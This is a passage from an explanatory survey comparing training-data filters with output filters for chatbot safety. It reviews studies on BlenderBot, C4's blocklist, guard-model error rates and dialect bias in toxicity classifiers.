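| Trained on novels | 50.5% | – |
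| Further trained on safer books | 60.0% | 13.7% |
| Plus safe user edits | 70.2% | 20.6% |
| Plus all user edits | 45.7% | 27.6% |
| Plus all user edits, with an output filter | 62.2% | 34.5% |

The last two rows are the most useful because they differ only in the filter. About 5% more users came back to the filtered version (1.345 divided by 1.276). The model trained on all the edits also kept more users than the one trained only on safe edits, perhaps because it had more examples to learn from. Users were therefore most likely to come back when the training data was unfiltered and the output was filtered.

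Lu and colleagues give no group sizes or margins of error, and the difference is small. If 10% of the first model's users came back, the last two figures would be 12.8% and 13.5%, and a standard test would need almost 40,000 users per model to detect that difference reliably. They also do not explain what users saw when the filter rejected something. People may return to an app out of habit or loneliness, so the return rate is only a rough measure of satisfaction. The study is some evidence against the idea that any filter drives users away, but does not show that filters attract them.

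### How well guard models read a conversation

Guard models have replaced the classifiers of 2020 to 2023, but they still miss many harmful texts. Hu tested four guard models on six sets of texts, including ToxiChat's Reddit threads. Each set had about 200 texts, roughly half of them harmful. Meta's Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of the harmful texts, and the 9-billion-parameter ShieldGemma missed 50.2%. In the 30-reply chat, miss rates like these would let an offensive reply through 65% and 79% of the time. However, the texts covered many kinds of harm besides offence, and ShieldGemma's policy covers only four kinds of harm.

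Six general-purpose models wrongly flagged 32.9% of harmless texts on average, a higher rate than any of the four guard models. Llama 3.1 flagged 85% of the harmless texts, while OLMo 2 flagged few of them but missed 54% of the harmful ones.

The 2% false-positive rate in the worked example is realistic for single messages. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) reported that Llama Guard wrongly rejected 33 of 1,805 harmless prompts, or 1.8%. Whole conversations give a classifier more chances to make a mistake. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) tested detectors on about 1,000 ordinary chats of two to 16 user turns. One detector, set to catch 90% of risky conversations, wrongly flagged 11.6% or 20% of the chats, depending on which version of a test set its developers had used to choose the threshold. A 2% error rate per turn would produce about the same share of wrongly flagged chats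 over six to 11 turns. Another detector flagged all of 120 harmless chats at one threshold, but none of the 1,000 at thresholds chosen on different data. A developer who reuses a threshold from someone else's test could therefore end up with a filter that blocks everything or nothing.

AI companions, chatbots that play a friend or partner, are probably the closest current products to the persona-based chatbots trained on Reddit. In *CompanionSafe*, Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) had ten current models play a companion while a simulated user pressed them to behave badly. The share of chats with an unsafe reply rose from 9.8% after one turn to 28.1% after seven. They then tested how well various models could tell whether the latest reply in such a chat was safe.

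| Model used as the filter | Correct |
|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 48.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 52.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 54.6% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, given the study's own policy | 59.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.0% |
| A guard model trained on similar chats | 73.5% |

Of the 857 examples, 528 were unsafe, so a filter that flagged every reply would have been correct 61.6% of the time. None of the ready-made guard models was that accurate, partly because the study counted harms such as manipulation and infidelity, which general guard models were not designed to catch. But insults were also a problem. When Llama Guard 3 was given the study's list of categories, its F1 score was 41 for hate speech and only 8 for verbal abuse.

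The test was also unusually hard. Most of the safe examples came from chats that turned unsafe on the next reply. Claude Sonnet 5 had supplied the labels, but when used as a filter with different instructions, it matched only 72% of them.

In *AICompanionBench*, Ren, Ebrahimi and Ma (2026) used real conversations instead, collected from screenshots that users of the companion app Replika had posted on Reddit. They had 20 general-purpose models classify 2,123 of the chats. On the 465 that a human annotator had found harmless, the false-positive rate ranged from 3% for a small Qwen model to 90% for Mistral Medium 3, with GPT-5.4 at 26% and Claude Opus 4.6 at 23%. These rates are far higher than a filter would produce in everyday use, because the team had kept only chats that at least four of six screening models flagged as unsafe.

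Still, they give some idea of which harmless chats models mislabel. In one, the user and the bot were acting out a story in which a man drags the user away while the bot's character looks for a way to escape, and some models labelled it physical aggression. An output filter that made the same mistake would interrupt the story with an apology or a new topic.

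## Whose speech the filters remove

A filter's false positives affect some groups more than others. Word lists and classifiers often treat the name of a group, such as "gay" or "Muslim", as a sign of offence. They do the same with reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves without hostility, and with African American English, a dialect with its own regular grammar that many Black Americans speak. A filter meant to protect these groups from insults can therefore remove what their members write, or what others write about them.

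### How a dialect comes to look offensive

Classifiers learn what counts as offensive from people's labels. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, examined the labels in two widely used collections of tweets, one of about 25,000 and one of about 100,000. They estimated each tweet's dialect with a model trained on 60 million tweets and US census data to associate words with Black, Hispanic and white populations. The more a tweet resembled African American English, the more likely crowdworkers were to label it offensive (a correlation of 0.42 in the smaller collection) or abusive (0.35 in the larger one).

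The team then trained a classifier on each collection and counted its mistakes on tweets it had not seen.

| Mistake | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly labelled offensive (smaller collection) | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Wrongly labelled abusive (larger collection) | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| Offensive or hateful, but passed as harmless (smaller collection) | 1.1% | 7.9% |
| Abusive, hateful or spam, but passed as harmless (larger collection) | 4.2% | 30.5% |

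The classifiers were too strict with one dialect and too lenient with the other. The 46.3% is probably unusual, because the smaller collection came from a search for tweets containing terms from a hate-speech database, which left few harmless tweets for the classifier to learn from. On the other hand, the crowdworkers' labels served as the correct answers, so the table counts no mistake when a worker wrongly called a harmless tweet offensive and the classifier agreed.

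Among users who had reported their race in a survey, the classifier trained on the smaller collection also labelled 20.0% of African American users' tweets offensive, against 13.5% of white users' tweets. This comparison does not depend on guessing anyone's dialect, but treating the gap as bias assumes that the two groups' tweets are equally offensive on average.

To find out whether the annotators were part of the cause, Sap and colleagues had new crowdworkers rate 1,351 tweets. Without information about the author, workers said that 42.5% of the tweets in African American English could offend someone. The figure fell to 33.1% when the instructions mentioned the dialect, and to 30.1% when they asked workers to consider the author's likely race. Some workers may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. But the text was the same each time, so a good part of its apparent offensiveness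 came from what the reader knew or assumed.

Whether a text is rated toxic also depends on who reads it. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), a study of 641 annotators, those who were more conservative gave higher toxicity ratings to African American English. Perspective API's ratings matched those of some groups of annotators better than others.

Removing all of a user's comments could make the bias much worse. Facebook's researchers tried a rule for BlenderBot that removed every Reddit user whose comments their classifier flagged more than 12% of the time. Their classifier was a different one, but if it had the error rates in the table's first row, a typical user who never wrote anything offensive would lose every comment if they wrote African American English, but would stay in the data if they wrote white-aligned English.

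### What a blocklist removed from the web

Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, studied C4, the collection of web pages used to train Google's T5 model. C4's developers had removed every page containing a word from a blocklist originally compiled to keep rude words out of a search engine's suggestions. Dodge and colleagues rebuilt the collection without the blocklist and compared the two versions, using the same dialect model as the study of tweets.

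| Most likely dialect of the page | Removed by the blocklist |
|---|---|
| African American English | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| Other | 7.2% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |

The blocklist reduced the ratio of African American English pages to white-aligned ones by 38%. African American English pages made up 0.07% of those left.

Much of the removed text was not obscene. Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the removed pages into 50 topics and found that only 16 topics, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others concerned medicine, science, law or politics. Among the identities they checked, mentions of sexual orientations had the strongest link with removal. They read a small sample of removed pages that mentioned lesbian or gay people, and judged 22% of the pages mentioning lesbian people and 36% of those mentioning gay people to be neither offensive nor sexual.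 Some of these were about same-sex marriage. Most of the sample was text the blocklist was meant to catch, but the blocklist also removed a substantial amount of ordinary writing about gay people's lives. The researchers recommend against using blocklists on web text at all.

Their dialect figures are less certain. For *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) asked three native speakers of African American English, all with some training in linguistics, to read C4 texts that the dialect model had labeled as African American English. They found features of the dialect in 44.7% of the texts where the model was 50% to 60% confident, but in only 23.0% of those where it was more than 90% confident. Many of the other texts were lists of search terms and musicians' names, so the 42% partly reflects the removal of junk. But grammatical features of the dialect, such as leaving out "is"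 in "he running", also became rarer after the blocklist was applied, so real examples were removed too.

Replacing the blocklist with a classifier does not solve the problem. Deas and colleagues tried 16 automatic filters for language, toxicity and quality on web pages, and 13 were more likely to remove African American English than mainstream English. In a separate test, most of the filters were also more likely to keep transcripts of spoken conversation than tweets. Reddit comments probably resemble the tweets more than the transcripts.

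### What happens to the model

These studies counted missing text and wrong labels. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), a different team from BlenderBot's, studied the effect on a model in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*. They tried four ways of making GPT-2 less toxic: further training on non-toxic comments, an output filter that drew ten continuations and showed the least toxic, and two methods that steered the model away from toxic words as it wrote. All four relied on the same labelled comments, in which toxic examples were disproportionately likely to mention minorities or contain African American English. Annotators unfamiliar with the dialect misjudge it, and people often aim abuse at minorities, so abusive text mentions those groups.

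The researchers gave the models the first halves of 100 tweets, 50 in African American English and 50 in white-aligned English, and asked crowdworkers to compare the continuations with those of the original GPT-2. Every method produced less toxic text but did worse on the African American English tweets than on the white-aligned ones, especially at staying on topic, so users who wrote in African American English would get off-topic replies more often.

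Perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns a text a lower probability, showed a similar gap. One of the steering methods multiplied it by 2.1 on harmless white-aligned tweets and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minorities. With the other method, the gap grew with the steering strength. Before steering, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on African American English as on white-aligned English, and at the strongest setting it was almost 400 times as high. Some of the damage may have come from tuning the methods on comments and testing them on tweets.

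The output filter left perplexity unchanged because it does not alter the model. It made the same kind of mistake in filtering responses, but a developer could replace its classifier without affecting how well the model reads the dialect.

### Both kinds of filter in one audit

A June 2026 audit, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), tested training-data filters and guard models on the same text. The researchers took 102,727 English pages from a 2024 web crawl and picked out sentences that mentioned someone's gender or origin. To find them, they searched for words such as nationalities and gender terms, and looked up named people in Wikidata.

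They tested four training-data filters:

- Hatebase, a list of mostly racist and misogynist slurs;
- the Shutterstock list of mainly sexual words, which is the blocklist used for C4;
- the toxicity classifier for Dolma, the training data of the OLMo models;
- HateBERT, a language model trained further on posts from subreddits that Reddit had banned for abuse.

The three guard models were Llama Guard 3, Qwen3Guard and MD-Judge, each with seven or eight billion parameters. Qwen3Guard can also label a text "controversial", which the researchers counted as a flag.

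| System | Flagged, mentioning cisgender people | Flagged, mentioning transgender people |
|---|---|---|
| Hatebase | 5.7% | 3.5% |
| Shutterstock list | 48.5% | 76.8% |
| Dolma classifier | 23.0% | 20.5% |
| HateBERT | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 21.5% | 38.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% |

The Shutterstock list and all three guard models flagged sentences about transgender people about one and a half times as often as sentences about cisgender people, or slightly more. They also flagged mentions of women more often than mentions of men. For Llama Guard 3, the rates were 30.1% and 19.4%. The other three filters did not flag sentences about transgender people more often, so a developer could have avoided this bias by choosing one of them.

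The percentages are high because they cover only sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged. The guard models flagged between 1.5% and 4.2% of the 257,210 sentences from the same pages that no filter had flagged.

Subject matter may explain part of the gap. If more of the flagged sentences about transgender people came from pornographic pages, even an unbiased filter for sexual content would flag them more often. The researchers did not compare sentences on the same subject. In their most extreme result, the Shutterstock list flagged 99.3% of sentences mentioning Central Americans, and Qwen3Guard flagged 98.7%. Rates that close to 100% may mean that many of the sentences came from a few similar websites.

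Two linguistics students read 500 of the sentences and decided whether they would remove each one from a training corpus. They would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged and 91.3% of what the guard models flagged. One sentence they would have kept was a reviewer's description of two film characters, a young lesbian and a drag queen. The students' most common reasons for keeping text were that it contained practical information or expressed a political view.

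The two students agreed on 85% of the sentences, but most of their answers were "keep". Like Krippendorff's alpha, Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.46, so chance alone would have produced about 72% agreement. Some of the remaining disagreement was about values. Annotators cited the objectification of sex workers as a reason to remove some adverts for sex, and the visibility of sex workers as a reason to keep others.

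The 500 sentences also overrepresented cases where the systems disagreed, so a typical flag is probably right more often than these figures suggest. The students were asked about training data, and someone might reasonably keep an advert for sex in a corpus of billions of pages but not want a chatbot to write one. The 91.3% is therefore weak evidence about how often guard models wrongly block replies. The audit also cannot show how often the systems would misjudge a Reddit reply in context, because the sentences came from web pages and the systems judged each one individually.

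### Reclaimed slurs and objections to hate

Most of the audit's sentences mention people in a group, and their writers may not belong to it. A filter that seems fair on such sentences can still be unfair to the way the group's own members talk. *SLAyiNG* (2025), a collection of queer slang, includes examples that annotators all classified as harmless. The Dolma classifier flagged 7.8% of them, and a version of HateBERT flagged 31.2%. HateBERT had flagged almost none of the audit's sentences about transgender people, though the two studies may have used different versions of it.

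Larger guard models handle such text better, though not well. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, used test sentences that experts had written to be hard to tell apart. The harmless ones included reclaimed slurs, denials of hateful claims, and replies that quote hate in order to object to it. The hateful ones contained no slurs or swearing. These are the English results:

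| System | Harmless sentences flagged | Hateful sentences missed |
|---|---|---|
| Word list | 52.7% | 60.7% |
| Toxicity classifier | 51.8% | 42.1% |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion parameters | 41.3% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion parameters | 26.2% | 8.6% |
| PolyGuard, 7 billion parameters | 60.7% | 0.7% |

The word list flagged more than half of the harmless sentences and still missed most of the hateful ones. The larger Qwen3Guard flagged fewer harmless sentences and caught more hateful ones than the smaller version, so a filter can reduce false alarms without missing more hate. PolyGuard caught nearly all the hateful sentences but also flagged most of the harmless ones. All three guard models were built to judge requests to a chatbot, and the test sentences are far harder to classify than everyday text. The researchers also run or advise a company that sells a different approach to moderation.

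Of the speech that filters remove, objections to hate matter most for a dialogue model. The smallest guard model flagged about 65% of the replies that quoted or mentioned hate in order to oppose it. Reddit users already seem to endorse insults more often than they object to them. A training-data filter with this fault would remove many of those objections, and an output filter would block the chatbot's own.

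### The harm of leaving the text in

Unfiltered data can also hurt the groups whose speech the filters remove. Toxic language is aimed mainly at minorities, as Sap and colleagues note, so a model trained on all of it learns insults and stereotypes about these groups. The C4 blocklist did some good, since readers in a study by Deas and colleagues found more texts that reinforced stereotypes about African American English or its speakers in the unfiltered version of C4 than in the filtered one. DialoGPT's developers used a different blocklist on their Reddit data, which may explain why the model showed no significant bias against Black or LGBTQ people.

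But a lot of harmful text remains after filtering. The readers thought that 24.5% of the African American English texts still in C4 reinforced stereotypes, though they hardly agreed on which ones. They also judged that about half of the texts with features of the dialect were probably not written by a native speaker. Some came from companies imitating the dialect on social media. So the blocklist removed text by real speakers, and a model would learn from the remaining imitations instead.

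Dodge and colleagues found another example in C4's filtered text. They tested a model built on T5 with 294,000 questions, such as which of two women, one Arab and one Jewish, was a bad driver. The model tended to favour Jewish people and disfavour Arabs. In C4, positive words made up 73.2% of the emotionally loaded words in paragraphs that mentioned "Jewish", compared with 65.7% for "Arab". A blocklist would not remove this difference, because it comes from millions of ordinary sentences.

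A less biased classifier is better for people who write in a dialect than a looser filter for everyone, because it can remove less of their speech while still catching the abuse they receive in that dialect. Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, trained a classifier to detect hate while ignoring signs of African American English. This substantially reduced false positives on the dialect with little loss of accuracy. Reclaimed slurs are harder to classify because members of the same community can disagree about them. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) found that automated moderation does not capture these differences.

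### Which mistakes a developer can undo

A developer who uses both filters can remove the same kind of speech twice. In the audit, the Shutterstock list flagged 76.8% of the sentences mentioning transgender people and Qwen3Guard flagged 68.3% of the same sentences, so at least 45.1% were flagged by both. For cisgender mentions, the two shares add up to only 92.1%, so there may have been no overlap. A model trained on the filtered data would have fewer examples of writing about transgender people, and the output filter would then block much of what the model wrote about them. Post-training may cause a further loss between the two filters. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites research in which reward models, which score a model's replies during post-training, tended to rate African American English lower.

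An output filter's mistakes are easier to find than a training-data filter's. The developer can keep a record of blocked replies, read a sample and adjust the filter. Hu found that when people reviewed a moderation model's lowest-confidence verdicts, the error rate on the rest fell for every model tested, by varying amounts. Nobody can review a reply while the user waits, so this review would have to happen afterwards, using the record.

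To correct a training-data filter's mistakes, the developer has to recover the deleted text and retrain the model. Outsiders usually cannot look for the mistakes because most developers do not release their filters or the filtered data, as Stranisci and Hardmeier found. Dodge and colleagues could measure what had been filtered out of C4 only because its developers had published the scripts that made it.

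Still, an output filter's mistakes affect particular people and accumulate as they send more messages. Suppose the filter also checks users' messages, as BlenderBot 3's did, and wrongly flags 2% of harmless messages in one dialect and 4% in another. Over 30 messages, it would interrupt 45% of the first group at least once, and 71% of the second. The second group would learn to write differently or stop using the chatbot.

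A chatbot trained on a dialect does not have to write in it. Deas and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which African American users preferred chatbots that replied in mainstream English. Those users still need a model that understands what they write, and an output filter cannot provide that understanding if a training-data filter has removed examples of the dialect.

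## Direct comparisons of the two filters

In most experiments that compare the two, output filters have let through fewer offensive replies than training-data filters, but researchers have seldom tested both on the same model with the same classifier. In theory, both filters can give users the same replies.

### When the two filters are equivalent

Let p(y | x) be the probability that a Reddit user answers context x with reply y, and suppose a model has learned these probabilities perfectly. Let s(x, y) be 1 if the safety classifier passes the reply in that context and 0 if it flags it. The probability that a draft passes is then

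$$Z(x)=\sum_{y}p(y\mid x)\,s(x,y)$$

Take an output filter that resamples until a draft passes. The user can see reply y because the model wrote it on the first draft, or on the second after one failure, or on the third after two failures, and so on. These probabilities add up to

$$q(y\mid x)=p(y\mid x)\,s(x,y)\left[1+(1-Z(x))+(1-Z(x))^2+\dots\right]=\frac{p(y\mid x)\,s(x,y)}{Z(x)}$$

Now suppose the developer filters the training data instead. If context x accounts for a share d(x) of the corpus, then x followed by y accounts for d(x)p(y | x). After the filter deletes the flagged replies, the share of the remaining replies to x that are y is

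$$\frac{d(x)\,p(y\mid x)\,s(x,y)}{d(x)\,Z(x)}=\frac{p(y\mid x)\,s(x,y)}{Z(x)}=q(y\mid x)$$

A model that learned the cleaned corpus perfectly would therefore write the same replies, equally often, as the unfiltered model with an output filter.

In the thread about the barking dog, suppose 100 people answer the comment that calls the neighbour too stupid to own a dog. Fifty agree, 10 add an insult, 30 say the comment is harsh and 10 change the subject. If the classifier flags the 60 replies that agree or add an insult, Z is 0.4. With resampling, the model needs 2.5 drafts on average, and the user sees an objection 75% of the time and a change of subject 25% of the time. If the developer deletes the 60 flagged replies before training, 30 of the remaining 40 are objections, so the model learns the same proportions.

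Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) make the same argument in reverse in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*. They imagine putting an output filter on a model that matches its training data, then training a new model on the outputs that pass. This amounts to training the new model on a filtered version of the original data. If the new model learned perfectly, it would have the same biases as the output filter.

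The function s records the classifier's verdict, which may be wrong. With the same classifier, both methods miss the same subtle insults and block the same harmless jokes. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on open AI models, suggests using a larger, slower classifier on training data, since no user is waiting for the result. That would take a lot of computing on a Reddit-sized corpus. The fastest time GLiGuard's developers measured for the 27-billion-parameter ShieldGemma was 85 milliseconds per check. At that speed, one chip would need about four years to check BlenderBot's 1.5 billion training examples one by one.

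### Why they differ in practice

The derivation assumes that the training-data filter deletes only flagged replies. Many filters also delete harmless replies to flagged contexts. In the dog thread, such a filter would delete all 100 replies, including the 30 objections. The formula then gives no prediction for that context, whereas an output filter is applied to a model trained on all 100 replies.

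Even a filter that ignores context leaves fewer examples of how to answer hostility. It deletes 60% of the replies in the dog thread but might delete only 1% in a thread about tomatoes. A real model learns less from 40 examples than from 100, although a perfect learner would not be affected.

Dialogue models write things that were not in their training data. A model that has learned the words "stupid" and "owner" from harmless comments can still combine them into an insult. If the developer only filters the training data, nothing checks the reply before the user reads it.

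Many chatbots give a fallback reply instead of resampling. In the dog thread, the user would then see an objection 30% of the time, a change of subject 10%, and the fallback 60%. BlenderBot used beam search, which extends several promising partial replies at once and returns the best finished one, so a second attempt would normally produce the same reply.

### Cleaning BlenderBot's training data

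In 2020, Xu and colleagues at Facebook tested both approaches on chatbots trained on Reddit. Training the 2.7-billion-parameter BlenderBot from scratch many times would have cost too much, so they tested two training-data filters on 400-million-parameter models. The filter that checks both context and reply left 70% of the data, and the filter that removes whole authors left 30%.

They also tested the replaced-reply method, replacing the reply with a change of subject in half of the flagged examples and deleting the other half. They then fine-tuned most of the models on polite conversations between crowdworkers and used a classifier to check the models' replies to Reddit contexts.

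| Training data | Replies flagged before fine-tuning | Replies flagged after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 15.9% | Not tested |
| Filtered by author | 11.1% | 6.4% |
| Filtered by context and reply | 5.8% | 6.8% |
| Replaced replies | 0.05% | 13.2% |
| Replaced replies, with more of them in fine-tuning | – | 0.2% |

The author filter deleted more than twice as much data as the other filter, but the resulting model produced almost twice as many flagged replies. Xu and colleagues conclude that many people who are usually inoffensive sometimes write toxic comments, and the author filter keeps all of those comments. They did not try the two filters together.

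A model that learned perfectly from data cleaned with the context-and-reply filter would have produced no flagged replies, provided the same classifier did the filtering and the checking. The 5.8% of replies that were still flagged have several possible causes. The team checked the replies with an older public classifier, which may have disagreed with the one that cleaned the data. The test also included hostile contexts of a kind the filter had removed from training. The experiment cannot separate these causes from ordinary learning errors.

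The results after fine-tuning are harder to interpret because the team did not report results for a fine-tuned version of the unfiltered 400-million-parameter model. In the 2.7-billion-parameter model, fine-tuning cut flagged replies from 19.3% to 10.0%. The same proportional drop would take the smaller model from 15.9% to about 8.2%, and the filters would then have removed only another one or two percentage points. This is a rough guess, since small and large models may respond differently to fine-tuning.

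Fine-tuning also removed most of the benefit of the replaced replies. Before fine-tuning, the model was almost never flagged, but it changed the subject so often that its replies to polite messages were poor. Fine-tuning on ordinary conversations improved those replies but raised the flagged rate to 13.2%, twice the rate for either filter. The rate dropped to 0.2% only when the team also put plenty of replaced replies into the fine-tuning data, and replies to polite messages were then about as good as those of the filtered models. A developer who cleans or edits only the pretraining data may therefore lose much of the protection during fine-tuning.

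### BlenderBot under deliberate provocation

For a harder test, Xu and colleagues reused the 180 provocative conversations from their test of style labels. Each model wrote the next reply, and three people judged whether it was acceptable. Crowdworkers also compared ordinary chats with each version of BlenderBot to chats with the original, and chose which bot they would prefer for a long conversation. The researchers then counted how often each version changed the subject in those chats.

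| Version of BlenderBot | Acceptable when provoked | Preferred to the original | Changes of subject in ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.0% | – | – |
| Output filter, standard classifier | 87.2% | 45% | 2.6% |
| Output filter, partly self-trained classifier | 83.9% | 51% | 0.3% |
| Output filter, classifier trained on adversarial chats | 94.4% | 47% | 0.3% |
| The same, plus a filter for sensitive topics | 96.6% | 51% | 4.8% |
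| Fine-tuned on replaced replies, standard classifier | 75.6% | 46% | 0.0% |
| Fine-tuned on replaced replies, partly self-trained classifier | 78.3% | 49% | 0.5% |
| Trained from scratch on replaced replies | 68.3% | 45% | 0.0% |

The partly self-trained classifier learned from human labels and also from labels that an earlier classifier had given to Reddit comments and other conversations.

None of these versions was significantly less popular than the original, but the test may have been too small to detect a modest drop. When the team tested a version with one stock sentence as its fallback, they counted a 40% to 60% split as significant but not a 45% to 55% split. Users in an argument they care about may also mind a change of subject more than crowdworkers reading someone else's chat do.

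The classifier trained on adversarial chats has an advantage in this test because its training data came from the same collection as the 180 conversations. On other messages from that collection, it had an F1 of 80.8 for finding unsafe ones, compared with 61.0 for the standard classifier. On three older sets of single messages, the two performed about equally. The 94.4% also comes from a fixed set of conversations with six other versions of the bot, so nobody could look for this filter's weaknesses.

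Even so, the output filters greatly increased the number of acceptable replies, from 99 out of 180 with the original model to 157 with the standard classifier and 170 with the classifier trained on adversarial chats.

### The same classifier in both places

The replaced-reply models allow a closer comparison, because the team used the same two classifiers to choose which training replies to replace and to filter output. With the standard classifier, 87.2% of replies were acceptable when the output was filtered and 75.6% when training replies were replaced. With the partly self-trained classifier, the figures were 83.9% and 78.3%. With 180 conversations, the 11.6-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but the 5.6-point gap could be.

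A model trained on replaced replies is learning to behave like an output filter with a fallback reply, which helps explain the gap between the two scores. If it learned perfectly from enough examples, it would change the subject whenever the filter would have, and the scores would match. The gap is therefore a rough measure of what the model failed to learn. It is only rough because the team also adjusted how often the replaced replies appeared in training.

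When the replaced replies had little weight in fine-tuning, the classifier flagged 7.5% of the model's replies to Reddit contexts, and the model changed the subject in 0.2% of them. At the highest weight, the classifier flagged 0.9%, but the model changed the subject in 66.1%. In polite conversations, it changed the subject at most 0.2% of the time at any weight. The model had therefore learned to distinguish hostile contexts from polite ones, but much of its safety on Reddit came from changing the subject.

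Output filtering also had lower rates of offensive messages than training-data filtering in chats where people tried to provoke the bots. Reviewers found 29.4% of the original BlenderBot's messages offensive. With the standard classifier, the rate was 9.9% for the output filter and 19.3% for the model trained on replaced replies. With the partly self-trained classifier, the rates were 10.9% and 24.2%. Each version was tested on more than 5,000 messages, but Xu and colleagues warn against using these rates to rank the models because the people provoking the bots differed in experience and improved over time.

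A later version of the study, *Bot-Adversarial Dialogue for Safe Conversational Agents* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2021), repeated the human test with 180 openly toxic Wikipedia comments. Between 97.8% and 98.3% of the replies from bots with output filters were acceptable, and the replaced-reply model did slightly better. Among the unprotected models, DialoGPT did best, at 68.3%, and GPT-2 worst, at 54.4%. Training on replaced replies seems to work well when hostility is easy to recognise, but less well when it is subtle.

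### The comparison that is still missing

The models trained on filtered data were about a seventh of BlenderBot's size, and none was given the adversarial test. The 2020 experiments therefore show that output filters protected BlenderBot better than replacing flagged replies in its training data did, but not how well deleting the flagged examples would have worked.

DialoGPT, whose developers filtered its training data, is the nearest substitute. It gave acceptable replies to 52.8% of the adversarial conversations, or 61.7% when made to write longer replies. BlenderBot's unfiltered, Reddit-only version scored 57.2%. These figures are not evidence that DialoGPT's filters helped it handle adversarial conversations. But the DialoGPT tested had only 345 million parameters, and its developers used much cruder filters than a safety classifier, so its score is weak evidence of how a large model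 trained on carefully filtered conversations would perform.

A fair test would need one BlenderBot trained on all the data, another trained only on the examples the classifier passed, and the same classifier as an output filter for each. It would also need a third model, trained on data that excludes flagged replies but keeps harmless replies to flagged contexts. Comparing the second and third models would show how much the loss of hostile contexts matters.

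### Training filters and output filters on web text

Welbl and colleagues at DeepMind came closer to this design, though they used general web text rather than conversations. They trained four versions of a 1.4-billion-parameter model. One was trained on all of C4, a web collection already filtered with a blocklist. For the other three, they removed documents with a Perspective API toxicity score above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05, which left 85%, 57% and 22% of the documents.

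Their output filter used a different classifier. The model wrote up to four continuations of a text, and the filter accepted the first with a toxicity score below 0.01. If none scored that low, it chose the one with the lowest score. The user therefore always got something the model had written, as with resampling, but the filter sometimes accepted a toxic continuation.

The test used 100,000 openings of web texts, called prompts, some toxic and some not. Each model wrote 25 continuations of every prompt, and the table shows how often at least one of the 25 had a Perspective score above 0.5. The models also wrote texts with no prompt.

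| Model | No prompt | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of C4 | 16% | 44% | 87% |
| 85% of documents kept | 9% | 28% | 63% |
| 57% kept | 11% | 20% | 56% |
| 22% kept | 4% | 17% | 41% |
| All of C4, with output filter | 1% | 5% | 31% |
| 85% kept, with output filter | 1% | 2% | 16% |
| 22% kept, with output filter | 1% | 1% | 8% |

The output filter did better than the strictest training-data filter, which had discarded more than three quarters of the documents. It did so even though the training-data filters used Perspective API, the same classifier that measured the results, and the output filter did not. However, the output filter allowed up to four attempts at each continuation, so generating text could take up to four times as much computation.

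Using both filters worked better than using either alone. When the model also had an output filter, removing just 15% of the training documents roughly halved the rate after toxic prompts, from 31% to 16%. The two filters used different classifiers, and the model trained on cleaner data was also more likely to produce at least one acceptable continuation in four attempts. If both filters had used the same classifier and the model had learned perfectly from the filtered data, adding the second filter would have changed nothing.

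The measure is strict because a prompt counts if even one of its 25 continuations is toxic. If every toxic prompt were equally risky, a rate of 1.5% per continuation would give the 31% in the table, and the unfiltered model's 87% would correspond to about 8%. Some prompts are riskier than others, so the average rates are probably higher than these estimates, but they are still much lower than the figures in the table.

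### What the stricter data filters cost

The strictest training-data filter made the model noticeably worse at predicting text, as measured by loss, the average of −log p over the tokens of a text, where p is the probability the model assigned to each token. The filter raised loss by 0.17 on the documents least likely to be toxic and by 0.9 on those most likely to be toxic. A rise of 0.9 means the model gave each token, on average, about 40% of the probability it would have given without the filter. The model's overall loss was about the same as that of an unfiltered model less than a third of its size.

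The mildest filter had a more selective effect, raising loss by only 0.03 on the least toxic documents but by 0.54 on the most toxic ones. This might be a good tradeoff for a customer-service bot, but a model meant to imitate a bad-tempered Reddit user needs to learn the kind of text that the filter made it worse at predicting.

Human raters found the filtered models' writing about as clear as the unfiltered model's. But filtering worsened predictions more for some groups than for others. The unfiltered model had almost the same loss on Wikipedia sentences about actors and actresses, and filtering raised the loss more on those about actresses. It also raised the loss more on sentences about several ethnic minorities than on those about European Americans, and more on tweets in African American English than on tweets in white-aligned English. Other researchers found the same difference between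 dialects when they made GPT-2 less toxic.

By the same measure, the output filter looks almost harmless. For a filter that picks the best of four texts, Welbl and colleagues calculated that loss would rise by at most 0.09 to 0.13 on sentences about each group. They warn against treating this as proof of fairness. Suppose a filter passes every text the classifier likes and accepts a flagged text with a small probability ε, drawing again when it rejects one. The filtered system then gives any text at least ε times its original probability, so for a text of n tokens, loss can rise by no more than

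$$-\frac{\ln\varepsilon}{n}$$

If ε is one in 100 million and the text has 1,000 tokens, the limit is only 0.018. A filter that rejected almost every long article about women could therefore leave the loss nearly unchanged. For a reply of 20 tokens, the limit is 0.92, so the problem is less severe in short chats. Still, a small change in loss is not evidence that an output filter treats groups equally, so its developer needs to count what it blocks and for whom.

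### When the toxicity score stops being useful

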